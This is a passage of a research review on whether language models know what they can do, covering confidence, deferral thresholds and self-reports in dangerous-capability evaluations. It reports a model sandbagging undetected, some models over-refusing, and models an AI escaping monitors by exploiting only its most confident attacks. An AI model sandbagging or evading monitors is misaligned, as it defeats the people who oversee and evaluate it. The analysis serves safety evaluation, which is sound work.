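The analysis assumes that each model places every question on a hidden scale of difficulty and says yes if the question falls below the model's own cutoff. Tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely two models' hidden scales agree, even if one model says yes far more often than the other. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, one shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models differed mainly in their cutoffs, which correspond to the criterion in signal detection theory. The pattern was weaker for law and general knowledge, and the method's assumptions failed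 for mathematics and programming.

Models could share a confidence scale and still be accurate, because they often fail on the same questions. Moran and Whiting therefore tested whether differences in confidence between models predicted differences in their results. If confidence reflects a model's own ability, a model that predicts success on a question should be more likely to succeed than one that predicts failure. On SQuAD, the rank correlation between these differences was only 0.037, and it disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy.

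Mathematics was an apparent exception. Its correlation of 0.072 remained among equally accurate models, but the effect came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The reasoning-trained models often solved the problem before saying whether they could, so their confidence reflected an attempt they had already made.

Moran and Whiting also took one or two models per test set, asked each the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes replies to predict its success. They compared this with the average reply of all the models, each asked once:

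| Test set | Model | AUROC, its own replies | AUROC, all models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |

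The group predicted a model's success at least as well as the model did, and usually better. This doesn't prove that the model had no private information, because averaging many predictions cancels out individual errors, and including the model's own reply could still make the average more accurate.

The correlations between differences are more direct evidence, but they come from single yes-or-no replies. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure will both reply yes, so the method can't distinguish them. Moran and Whiting chose this format because models use graded scales inconsistently. Their results show that these replies contained little information specific to each model, but more detailed ratings might contain more.

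The paper extends Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, a company blog post that covered 19 models on SQuAD only. The same two researchers worked on both, so the paper does not independently confirm the post's findings. In the post, they also adjusted the internal activations of Mistral-7B, a small model, along a single direction. By changing only the strength of the adjustment, they could match each of the 19 models' replies about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement would be easy to get, since a model that always said yes would match most replies from a model that nearly always says yes.

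### Information inside the model

A model's internal activations might contain information about whether it will answer correctly that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Researchers test for this by training probes, which are simple classifiers that take the activations as input. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after each model had processed a question but before it began to answer. Probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether the answer would be correct, including on other kinds of factual question, and did so better than the model's stated confidence.

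But activations also contain information about the question itself, so a successful probe could be using either that or information specific to the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) separates the shared information, such as the question's subject, from the model-specific information, such as whether the model has learned the relevant fact.

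*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than the activations of other models that read the same question. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, which could hide an advantage, as in the example of models A and B.

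On questions where two models' results differed, a model's own activations predicted whether its factual answers were correct better than the other model's activations did. In a version of the test with a larger fourth model, the average advantage on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. There was no advantage in mathematics, even on questions where the models' results differed. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that each model remembers different facts, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on its structure.

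Choosing only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong probably exaggerates the gap. If the other model's activations contain information about its own success, that information will predict the wrong result for the first model on these questions. But this can happen only if activations contain private information, so the result is still evidence that they do.

A more artificial test is to change a model's activations and ask the model whether anything changed. Ferrara (2026) did this with eight models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* and compared their replies with those from unchanged runs. Across 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, the replies distinguished changed from unchanged runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, effectively chance. Yet probes detected the change in these two models with 96% and 75% accuracy, and after special training, one of the two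 reported such changes almost perfectly.

Before that training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no reply every time, but it stated lower confidence in that reply when Ferrara had changed its activations. Its stated confidence separated changed from unchanged runs with an AUROC of 0.647, so stated confidence can contain information that a yes-or-no reply doesn't. But the change may have lowered the confidence figure directly, as it might alter any other output, without the model detecting the change.

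Singh and colleagues found a related problem in earlier work that seemed to show models detecting such changes. When they used an unusual prompt to push four models towards a concept, the models often reported that someone had altered their activations. The models may have detected only that something was odd. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still describes privileged access in language models as debated.

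### When an outside predictor is good enough

The source of a prediction may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models, then had it judge new answers from each. For both Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-27B, it predicted correctness better than a predictor trained only on that model's own record. Its AUROC was 0.890 compared with 0.857 for Llama, and 0.865 compared with 0.811 for Gemma.

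This kind of predictor suits a company that gives a model many similar tasks and can check the results. It is less suitable for a new kind of task or a newly retrained model, because the old records may no longer apply. Xiao and colleagues found that their predictor transferred less well to new question sets than to new models, although recalibrating it on 5% of a new set helped. A model with privileged access could in principle judge its chances of success without these records.

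Self-knowledge would also help users choose between models. Models A and B in the example each get 70 of the 100 questions right. A difficulty score is the same for both, so it can't show which one to use, and the expected score remains 70. If each model could accurately predict which questions it would get right, a user could send each question to a model that would succeed, whenever there was one, and get 80. Judging by Moran and Whiting's evidence, asking today's models whether they can answer would achieve little of that gain.

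## Evidence on deciding when to defer

Confidence based only on a general sense of difficulty can still be useful for deciding when to defer, as long as using it improves results.

### The threshold for attempting a task

Suppose a success earns a reward r, a failure costs k, and declining earns nothing. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit from an attempt is:

p × r − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero when:

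p > k ÷ (r + k)

If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $1, a model should attempt any task on which its chance of success is above 50%. If a failure costs $9, the threshold rises to 90%.

Passing a task to a person usually costs something too. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) compare the cost of the person's time with the cost of an error. The model should act on its own answer when the chance that the answer is right is above 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of error). If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the threshold is 75%. This is the same rule as before, because a right answer saves the $5 review and a wrong one costs $15 more than the review would have.

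Their formula assumes that the person is always right. If the person is right only 90% of the time, the threshold in this example drops from 75% to 65%, because deferring no longer removes all the risk of error.

### How bias and sensitivity affect profit

The average profit over many tasks depends on three more quantities. One is f, the share of tasks the model can do. The others are the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of doable tasks it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of undoable tasks it accepts. Barkan and colleagues give the formula:

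expected profit per task = r × f × TPR − k × (1 − f) × FPR

For the earlier GPT-4.1 example, with half the tasks doable and $1 at stake on each, the formula gives:

| How the model chooses | TPR | FPR | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts when its estimate is above 50% | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Accepts when its estimate is above 97% | 20 points above FPR | | about $0.10 |
| Has perfect self-knowledge | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |

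A user with a record of GPT-4.1's past results can correct its bias by raising the threshold to 97%. No other threshold does better, so closing the remaining 40-cent gap would require better sensitivity.

Weak sensitivity is worth even less when the decision isn't finely balanced. To see why, we can calculate the best possible profit for two hypothetical models with equally wide evidence curves. One has a d′ of 0.5, which is about what GPT-4.1's estimates imply, and the other has a d′ of 2. The best criterion for each is:

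best c = ln[k(1 − f) ÷ (r × f)] ÷ d′

With a reward of $1 for each success, the average profits per task are:

| Doable tasks | Penalty | Accept all or none, whichever is better | d′ = 0.5 | d′ = 2 | Perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 | $0 | $0.10 | $0.34 | $0.50 |
| 80% | $1 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.69 | $0.80 |
| 20% | $1 | $0 | $0.00 | $0.09 | $0.20 |
| 50% | $9 | $0 | $0.00 | $0.15 | $0.50 |

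When the model can do 80% of the tasks, a d′ of 0.5 raises profit by less than a tenth of a cent over accepting everything. When failure costs $9, the same model should decline almost everything. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the share of doable tasks. Current models' estimates beat chance only in a fairly narrow middle range.

Correcting bias with a threshold also requires the bias to stay the same across sets of tasks. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A threshold of 97% that works on hard tasks could therefore make a model decline easy tasks it would almost certainly complete.

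### An experiment with paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from their results to choose better. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it. Its context included its earlier decisions, solutions and results, along with advice to be more careful if it had accepted contracts and failed.

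The contracts used only the short coding tasks that either all the original models had solved or all had failed. Each model worked through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine contracts of these two kinds. Half the contracts at each position were therefore doable, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose substantially. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, the same share that a model with perfect self-knowledge would accept. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profit stayed close to zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

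The successful models' AUROCs rose only slightly, so they became little better at telling which contracts they could complete. Their profits rose because they became more cautious. Raising GPT-4.1's threshold from 50% to 97% has the same effect, but the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more cautious on their own.

All the models remained overconfident, still predicting success on more than half of the contracts after failing many of them. In many of the larger models, the acceptance rate fell much more than confidence did, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated confidence exceeded a threshold, but that threshold was above the 50% that would maximise expected profit. A model with a threshold of 70%, for example, gives a $1 loss 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times the weight of a $1 gain. Risk aversion would lower the average profit of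 a well-calibrated model, but in this experiment it partly offset the models' overconfidence.

These contracts may have been easier to judge than ordinary work, because a general sense of difficulty could be enough to tell the two kinds apart. Barkan and colleagues also kept reasoning off, as in their first test with these tasks.

### Accuracy gained by answering fewer questions

A user who can't put a price on errors can instead decide what share of a model's answers to trust. In the third version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli calculated how accurate four small models would be on trivia questions if they gave only the half of their answers with the highest token-probability confidence. This version corrects a marking program that had rejected many right but wordy answers, and the correction moves Mistral's confidence from the most informative of the four to third. The paper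 gives exact gains for the other three models:

| Model | All answers | More confident half | Less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 45.3% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of withheld answers that were right and so lost to the user. For Gemma, this was almost half.

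The models with the most informative confidence gained the most, and the rank correlation between gain and normalised information was 1.00. Four models have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The two measures also use the same confidence values and the same marks, so we should expect some agreement.

The match also depends on how we measure the gain. Llama-3-8B-Base gained the most points, but it also had the most room to improve. With perfect confidence it could have gained 47.8 points, compared with 41.6 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Measured as a share of the possible gain, the Instruct model did better (59% against 55%), so the correlation would no longer be perfect.

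### Whether models act on their own confidence

Cacioli's figures show what a user could achieve by filtering answers, but a model that decides for itself when to decline may do much worse. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated them with an extra option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers, but also 337 fewer right ones.

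GPT-4o's token probabilities contained enough information to do far better, with an AUROC of 0.90 when the model had to answer every question. If the probabilities for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, keeping the same number of answers but choosing those with the highest probabilities would have given about 94% accuracy. The prompt may explain some of the unnecessary refusals, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

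Still, GPT-4o's token-probability confidence from the first round predicted its refusals about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or wording did. Verbal confidence helped predict refusals in all four models analysed, even after accounting for token probabilities.

To test whether confidence causes refusals, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B while it answered. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it as far as they could. However, they based the change on the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline, so they may have altered its tendency to decline directly rather than through its confidence.

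### Responding to stated risks and penalties

A model that uses its confidence well should also become more cautious when errors are more serious. Servajean and Servajean tested this with their three sentence tasks. They described one of the two answers as high-risk in one version of the prompt, described the other as high-risk in a second, and didn't mention risk in a third. A cautious model should shift its criterion so that it needs stronger evidence before giving the high-risk answer.

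GPT-5's criterion moved in the right direction on every task, falling below −0.6 when one answer was risky and rising above 0.6 when the other was. Across all three models, 22 of the 27 comparisons between prompts showed a clear shift towards caution. In the other five, all from DeepSeek and Mistral, the shift was either not significant or its size was too uncertain to count.

For an observer with a d′ of 2.3, a shift of this size, from a criterion of 0 to 0.6, cuts the rate of wrongly giving the risky answer from 12% to 4% but raises the rate of wrongly avoiding it from 12% to 29%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is. The experiment tested only the direction of the shift.

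Ideally, a warning about risk would change only the criterion, but d′ also changed clearly in four comparisons, three of them for GPT-5. It changed by as much as 41% on the missing-word task. The warnings may therefore have affected how well the models did the task as well as how cautious they were. The shifts towards caution remained when Servajean and Servajean divided the criterion by d′ to allow for the changes in d′.

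Models seem less likely to decline to answer altogether. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer and none for declining, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined, even on extremely hard questions and when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

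Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule themselves, using the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised all ten models' average scores at penalties of 10 or more. Every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question, because the rule corrected how the models acted on their confidence but not their overconfidence. GPT-5-nano, which had the lowest average stated confidence at 51%, came closest to zero.

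This may be compatible with the contract experiment, where models' decisions mostly fitted their stated confidence. The contracts had equal rewards and penalties, and the models were given the result of each attempt. A model could apply a consistent threshold in that setting and still fail to adjust it for a penalty of 100.

Models may also learn not to decline because of how common tests are graded. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular tests it reviews use right-or-wrong grading. The paper proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for errors. With a reward of one point for a right answer, the threshold rule gives a penalty of nine points at a threshold of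 90%.

### Decisions about loans, bookings and comments

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested deferral with records of real human decisions. Eight models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would find a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer. Each model then decided whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

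To separate caution from self-knowledge, the researchers gave models an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would defer on half its cases. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, so two models from the same family could need very different instructions. Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its estimated threshold was above 100%.

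When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, they inferred each model's expected accuracy from how often it deferred. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an expected accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions its expected accuracy was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments, so no single threshold could correct both errors.

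The researchers then told two of the models that an error would cost four times as much as a review, which makes 75% the right threshold. They again supplied the accuracy figure and measured how often the models made the right choice between acting and deferring:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
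| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to work through the cost calculation taught it to apply the threshold rule and raised its score to nearly 100%, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data. But the model did not learn to judge its own accuracy. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it invented one, usually between 75% and 85%. In the two subjects tested this way, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a review.

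### Training a model to follow a confidence target

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to use their own uncertainty to decide whether to answer. The user states a target in the prompt, such as 90%, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above that target. During training, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses p ÷ (1 − p) points, where p is the target.

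An earlier attempt with the same rewards had failed, and He and colleagues trace this to the training algorithm. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, these steps turn the rewards into +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The model therefore can't learn that a 9-point error is worse than a 1-point error. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties would not dominate training.

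Their 4-billion-parameter model did learn to adjust to the accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. This was still about nine points short of the 90% target. Anyone relying on such a target would need to check how often the model meets it on their own tasks.

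### Passing work to people and other models

The best threshold also depends on who is available to take the deferred tasks. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a limited number of experts review a model's uncertain answers. As the queue grows, deferring costs more. If waiting raises the cost of a review from $5 to $10 and an error still costs $20, the threshold for letting the model answer falls from 75% to 50%.

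The system also has to learn how reliable the model's confidence is, but experts review only the answers the system passes to them. If it always accepts answers given with 95% confidence, it gets no data on how many of them are wrong. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate of accuracy at each confidence level, so it defers more at first and less as evidence builds up.

A system can also try a stronger model before it involves a person. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares quotes for businesses, passes uncertain cases from a fast model to a slower one and then to a person. It sets its thresholds on calibrated token probabilities to meet a target error rate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes letting a weaker model hand over to a stronger one partway through an answer, based on an updated estimate of whether it will succeed. This could avoid wasted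 work, but only if the estimates become more informative as the model proceeds, and on long software jobs they mostly didn't.

When a person makes the final decision, they also need to know which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The participants, 301 across all the experiments, estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence.

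People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence in the same answers separated them better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The researchers also varied the wording, so that some explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure". They then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and more accurately distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

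However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate in these cases. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Deferral would improve decisions like these only if the person knew more than the model or could check its answer.

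## What self-reports can add to dangerous-capability evaluations

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the serious mistake is for a model to say it can't do something it can, because a developer might then release it without noticing a harmful ability. This differs from deciding whether to defer, where overclaiming is usually the worse mistake. Some false reports could be deliberate. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. But even an honest model can be wrong about its abilities, which limits what evaluators can learn by asking it.

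### What evaluators need to establish

Evaluators usually want evidence that a capability is absent. A single success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how little evidence there can be about a dangerous capability. One threshold is whether the model could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The automated evidence came from two tasks, with eight attempts under each set of conditions. Experts also tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how useful it was. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it zero. Anthropic adds that getting the most scientific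 help from a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers who have used one for a long time.

Asking a model what it can do takes very little effort compared with running a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a poorly designed test can't directly hide the model's answer. How useful self-reports are depends on how often they are wrong.

### How much a denial is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 dangerous tasks are within a model's reach. The model says "I can" on 90% of those and on 70% of the rest, like the earlier example with a d′ of 0.76:

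| | Within reach | Out of reach | Share within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can" | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| "I can't" | 10 | 270 | 3.6% |

A denial lowers the chance that a task is within reach from 10% to 3.6%, while an "I can" raises it only to 12.5%. If b is the share of tasks within reach before we ask, and TPR and FPR now refer to "I can" replies, the general formula is:

P(within reach | "I can't") = b(1 − TPR) ÷ [b(1 − TPR) + (1 − b)(1 − FPR)]

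The model denies being able to do 10% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't, so its denial cuts the odds that it can do this task to a third of what they were. One failed attempt would cut the odds by the same amount if the model succeeded in two out of three attempts at tasks it can do. Evaluators can get more evidence from further attempts, but if the denial was wrong, the model will probably give the same wrong answer when asked again.

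A 3.6% chance per task also accumulates across tasks. If a model denies being able to do each of 20 such tasks and its errors are independent, the chance that it can do at least one is 1 − 0.964²⁰, or about 52%. Twenty denials are therefore not much reassurance where one success could cause severe harm.

Better sensitivity helps, but the effect on denials depends on where the model sets its criterion:

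| d′ | "I can" when within reach | "I can" when out of reach | Chance after "I can't" | Chance after "I can" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 90% | 70% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 24% | 1.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 4% | 1.1% | 70% |
| 0.76 | 99% | 94% | 1.9% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 63% | 0.3% | 15% |

In the top three rows, greater sensitivity mostly improves the "I can" reports. The chance that the model can do a task it has denied being able to do can't fall below about 1.1% in these rows, because the model still denies one in ten of the tasks it can do. To make its denials safer to rely on, the model has to say "I can" more readily, as in the bottom two rows. Overconfidence is therefore less of a problem here than in deferral, although it leaves few denials to use, only about 5% of all tasks in the fourth row.

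### Why the error rates must come from similar tasks

These figures assume that the evaluator knows how often the model is wrong on the tasks in question. Error rates measured on ordinary programming may not apply to virology. Liu and colleagues leave open whether models' metacognitive skill carries over between domains, and in Cacioli's *Atlas*, the subjects on which confidence was most informative differed from model to model.

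On dangerous subjects, models often write "I can't" when they mean that they won't, which makes their denials less informative. Suppose the model in the first table answers "I can't" to half of all questions regardless of its ability. Its rate of saying "I can" falls to 45% for tasks it can do and 35% for tasks it can't, and a denial now lowers the chance that it can do a task only from 10% to 8.6%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a second model to distinguish refusals from wrong answers in three of its biology tests. Evaluators could sort self-reports in the same way.

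They could also question a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, but its error rates might differ from the released model's. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its work with experts, and suspects that weaknesses such as poor judgment were more pronounced in it.

The wording of the question matters too. An evaluator wants to know what the model could do with the best tools a malicious user might assemble. If the model's answer covers only the tools it currently has, "I can't" could be accurate even if the model would be dangerous with better ones.

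### Choosing which tasks to test harder

Self-reports are better suited to setting priorities than to ruling capabilities out. If an evaluator uses them to decide what to test more thoroughly, a false "I can" wastes some testing time but doesn't hide a danger.

Suppose the evaluator can test only 100 of the 1,000 tasks thoroughly. A random sample of all the tasks would include about 10 that are within reach, and a random sample of the "I can" group would include 12 or 13. If the model gives percentages instead, the evaluator can test the 100 tasks with the highest estimates. Assuming equally wide bell curves, about 26 of those would be within reach with a d′ of 0.76, and 61 with a d′ of 2.

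Real models' estimates may vary too little for this, as Gemini 3 Pro's did on hard coding tasks. Many evaluations also have too few tasks to need a shortlist, though self-reports could still help evaluators decide which tasks should get more attempts or better tools.

Other sources might predict a model's abilities as well as its self-reports do. *Strangers to Themselves* compared models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in to a user's pushback, with what they did. When models saw the exact test items, their predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour, compared with 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general". This concerns behaviour rather than ability, but Moran and Whiting found something similar for ability when they pooled models' replies. An evaluator should therefore check whether a model's self-reports add anything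 to estimates from other models or human experts. Self-reports would be most valuable for a new model that can do something earlier ones couldn't, because a general sense of what is hard for AI would be out of date.

Tasks left off the shortlist also need some testing, because even with a d′ of 2, the shortlist would omit 39 of the 100 tasks the model can do.

### Finding failures caused by the test

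If a model fails a task it predicted it would complete, the test may be faulty. For example, Beam's evaluators had to remove a dollar sign from answers before scoring them, because it would have made the model seem less capable. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), two models sometimes gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, so the evaluators used a language model to extract the answers.

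Overconfidence makes these cases hard to find. Suppose a faulty test scores 20 of the 100 successes in the example as failures, bringing the recorded failures to 920. About 2.2% of these are due to the fault. If the evaluator reviews only the failures where the model had answered "I can", there are 648 to check, and only 2.8% are due to the fault. With a d′ of 2, there are about 231 to check, and 7.8% are due to the fault.

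Comparing whole tests may work better than looking at single failures. If a model usually overestimates its score by 20 points but overestimates it by 60 on one test, the evaluator has a reason to check whether that test's format, tools or time limits lowered the score. The gap could also mean that the test is unusually hard, since models' estimates often fall less than their scores do on harder tests. Reading a sample of the failed attempts would help distinguish these explanations, and is worth doing whatever the model predicted.

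### Estimating performance on tasks that can't be run

Some tasks are too dangerous to test, such as releasing a pathogen or attacking a working power grid, and others would take months of laboratory work. Self-reports might seem most useful for these tasks, because there are no test results to use instead.

In principle, an evaluator could correct the model's replies for its known error rates. If it says "I can" on a share y of the tasks, the estimated share within its reach is:

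b = (y − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With 72% "I can" replies and error rates as in the first table, the estimate is (0.72 − 0.70) ÷ (0.90 − 0.70) = 10%. If the true false-positive rate is 68%, the estimate should be 18%, and if it is 72%, the estimate should be zero. When sensitivity is this weak, an error of two percentage points in the false-positive rate can hide a considerable capability or suggest one that doesn't exist. With a d′ of 2, the same error would only move the estimate to about 7% or 13%.

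The TPR is even harder to estimate, because measuring it requires tasks that the model is known to be able to do, and there may be none if the model has never succeeded at anything comparable. Even twenty such tasks would be too few. If the model had said "I can" on 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR would run from about 68% to 99%. With a base rate of 10% and an FPR of 70%, the chance that the model can do a task it says it can't do could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 10.5%. That range includes the base rate, so the denial might carry no information.

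Evaluators could calibrate the model on safer substitute tasks, but these may not resemble the real task closely enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. It is at least as uncertain whether a model that accurately judges its own written answers would also accurately judge its chances of success in a laboratory.

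Another approach is to test the parts of a task separately. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates whether a model could replicate itself by combining its success rates on the sub-tasks involved. These rates are observed, though the model might still fail to put the steps together. Self-reports are a poor substitute for observed rates because small errors at each step compound. If a model succeeds at each of five independent steps 80% of the time, it will complete all five 33% of the time. If it reports a 95% success rate per step, the estimate for all five will be 77%.

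### Self-knowledge as a risk in itself

The self-knowledge that would help evaluators could also help an agent avoid failures that would expose it, as in the cyberattack example above. In an earlier online post, Barkan and colleagues show how much this could matter by modeling an AI that tries to copy its own parameters to an outside computer.

The AI meets a series of possible security weaknesses and is able to exploit a share f of them. It attempts an exploit whenever its confidence is above some threshold. If the attempt works, it escapes. If the attempt fails, monitors catch it with probability p, and the developer shuts it down. At each weakness, the chance of escape is f × TPR and the chance of capture is (1 − f) × FPR × p. The probability that escape comes first is therefore:

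P(escape) = f × TPR ÷ [f × TPR + (1 − f) × FPR × p]

If the monitors catch every failure, p is 1 and the probability of escape equals the probability that an "I can" answer is correct. With the figures in the first table, self-knowledge raises the probability of escape from 10% to 12.5%.

But an AI that has time to wait will do better. Suppose its d′ is still only 0.76, but it raises its threshold until it attempts just 5% of the exploits that would fail. It will then attempt about 19% of those that would work, and its probability of escape rises to 29%. It can pass up most of its opportunities because it needs only one exploit to work. Weak self-knowledge can therefore be more useful to an attacker, who can act on only the most confident predictions, than to an evaluator, who needs the model to be right when it says it can't do something.

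Barkan and colleagues estimated the effect with their short coding tasks, treating each task as a weakness. They set the chance of escape without self-knowledge at 5%, and accounting for confidence roughly doubled that chance for many models. The estimates showed no upward trend for newer and more capable models. They are very uncertain because they depend on the few tasks where a model was most confident. Ordinary coding is also an imperfect substitute for a real escape, which would require code that monitors overlook.

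Evaluators who want to track this risk should measure how often a model succeeds when it is most confident, because that rate could rise while an average such as the AUROC stays the same. In their later paper, Barkan and colleagues propose testing how confident a model is before it attempts tasks that involve hiding behaviour from a monitor. They think models' poor self-knowledge currently limits several kinds of risk, but warn that it could improve quickly.

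### What developers and testers do

It is hard to find public examples of developers using a model's predictions of its own success as evidence about dangerous capabilities. The chemical and biological evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card rely on task scores, expert ratings and an exercise in which biologists worked with the model, and none of them uses such predictions.

Self-assessment indirectly affects one of the task scores. The model had up to 24 hours to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and was told to keep improving its solution until it was confident that more work wouldn't help. An overconfident model might stop too early and score below its real ability.

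For automated AI research, Anthropic relies mainly on its staff's experience working with the model. It also surveyed staff about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether it could soon replace entry-level researchers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent evaluation group METR, notes that one respondent never directly answered that question. These human forecasts of what a model can do need to be checked against results, just as a model's forecasts would.

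Anthropic treats poor self-assessment as evidence that a model is less dangerous. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold partly because of the model's "poor technical calibration", meaning that the model gave estimates without hedging and made plans that ignored limits on space and staff. Experts also found that some of its yield and dose figures were guesses, and that it dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of its errors, so these weaknesses would hinder a novice more than an expert.

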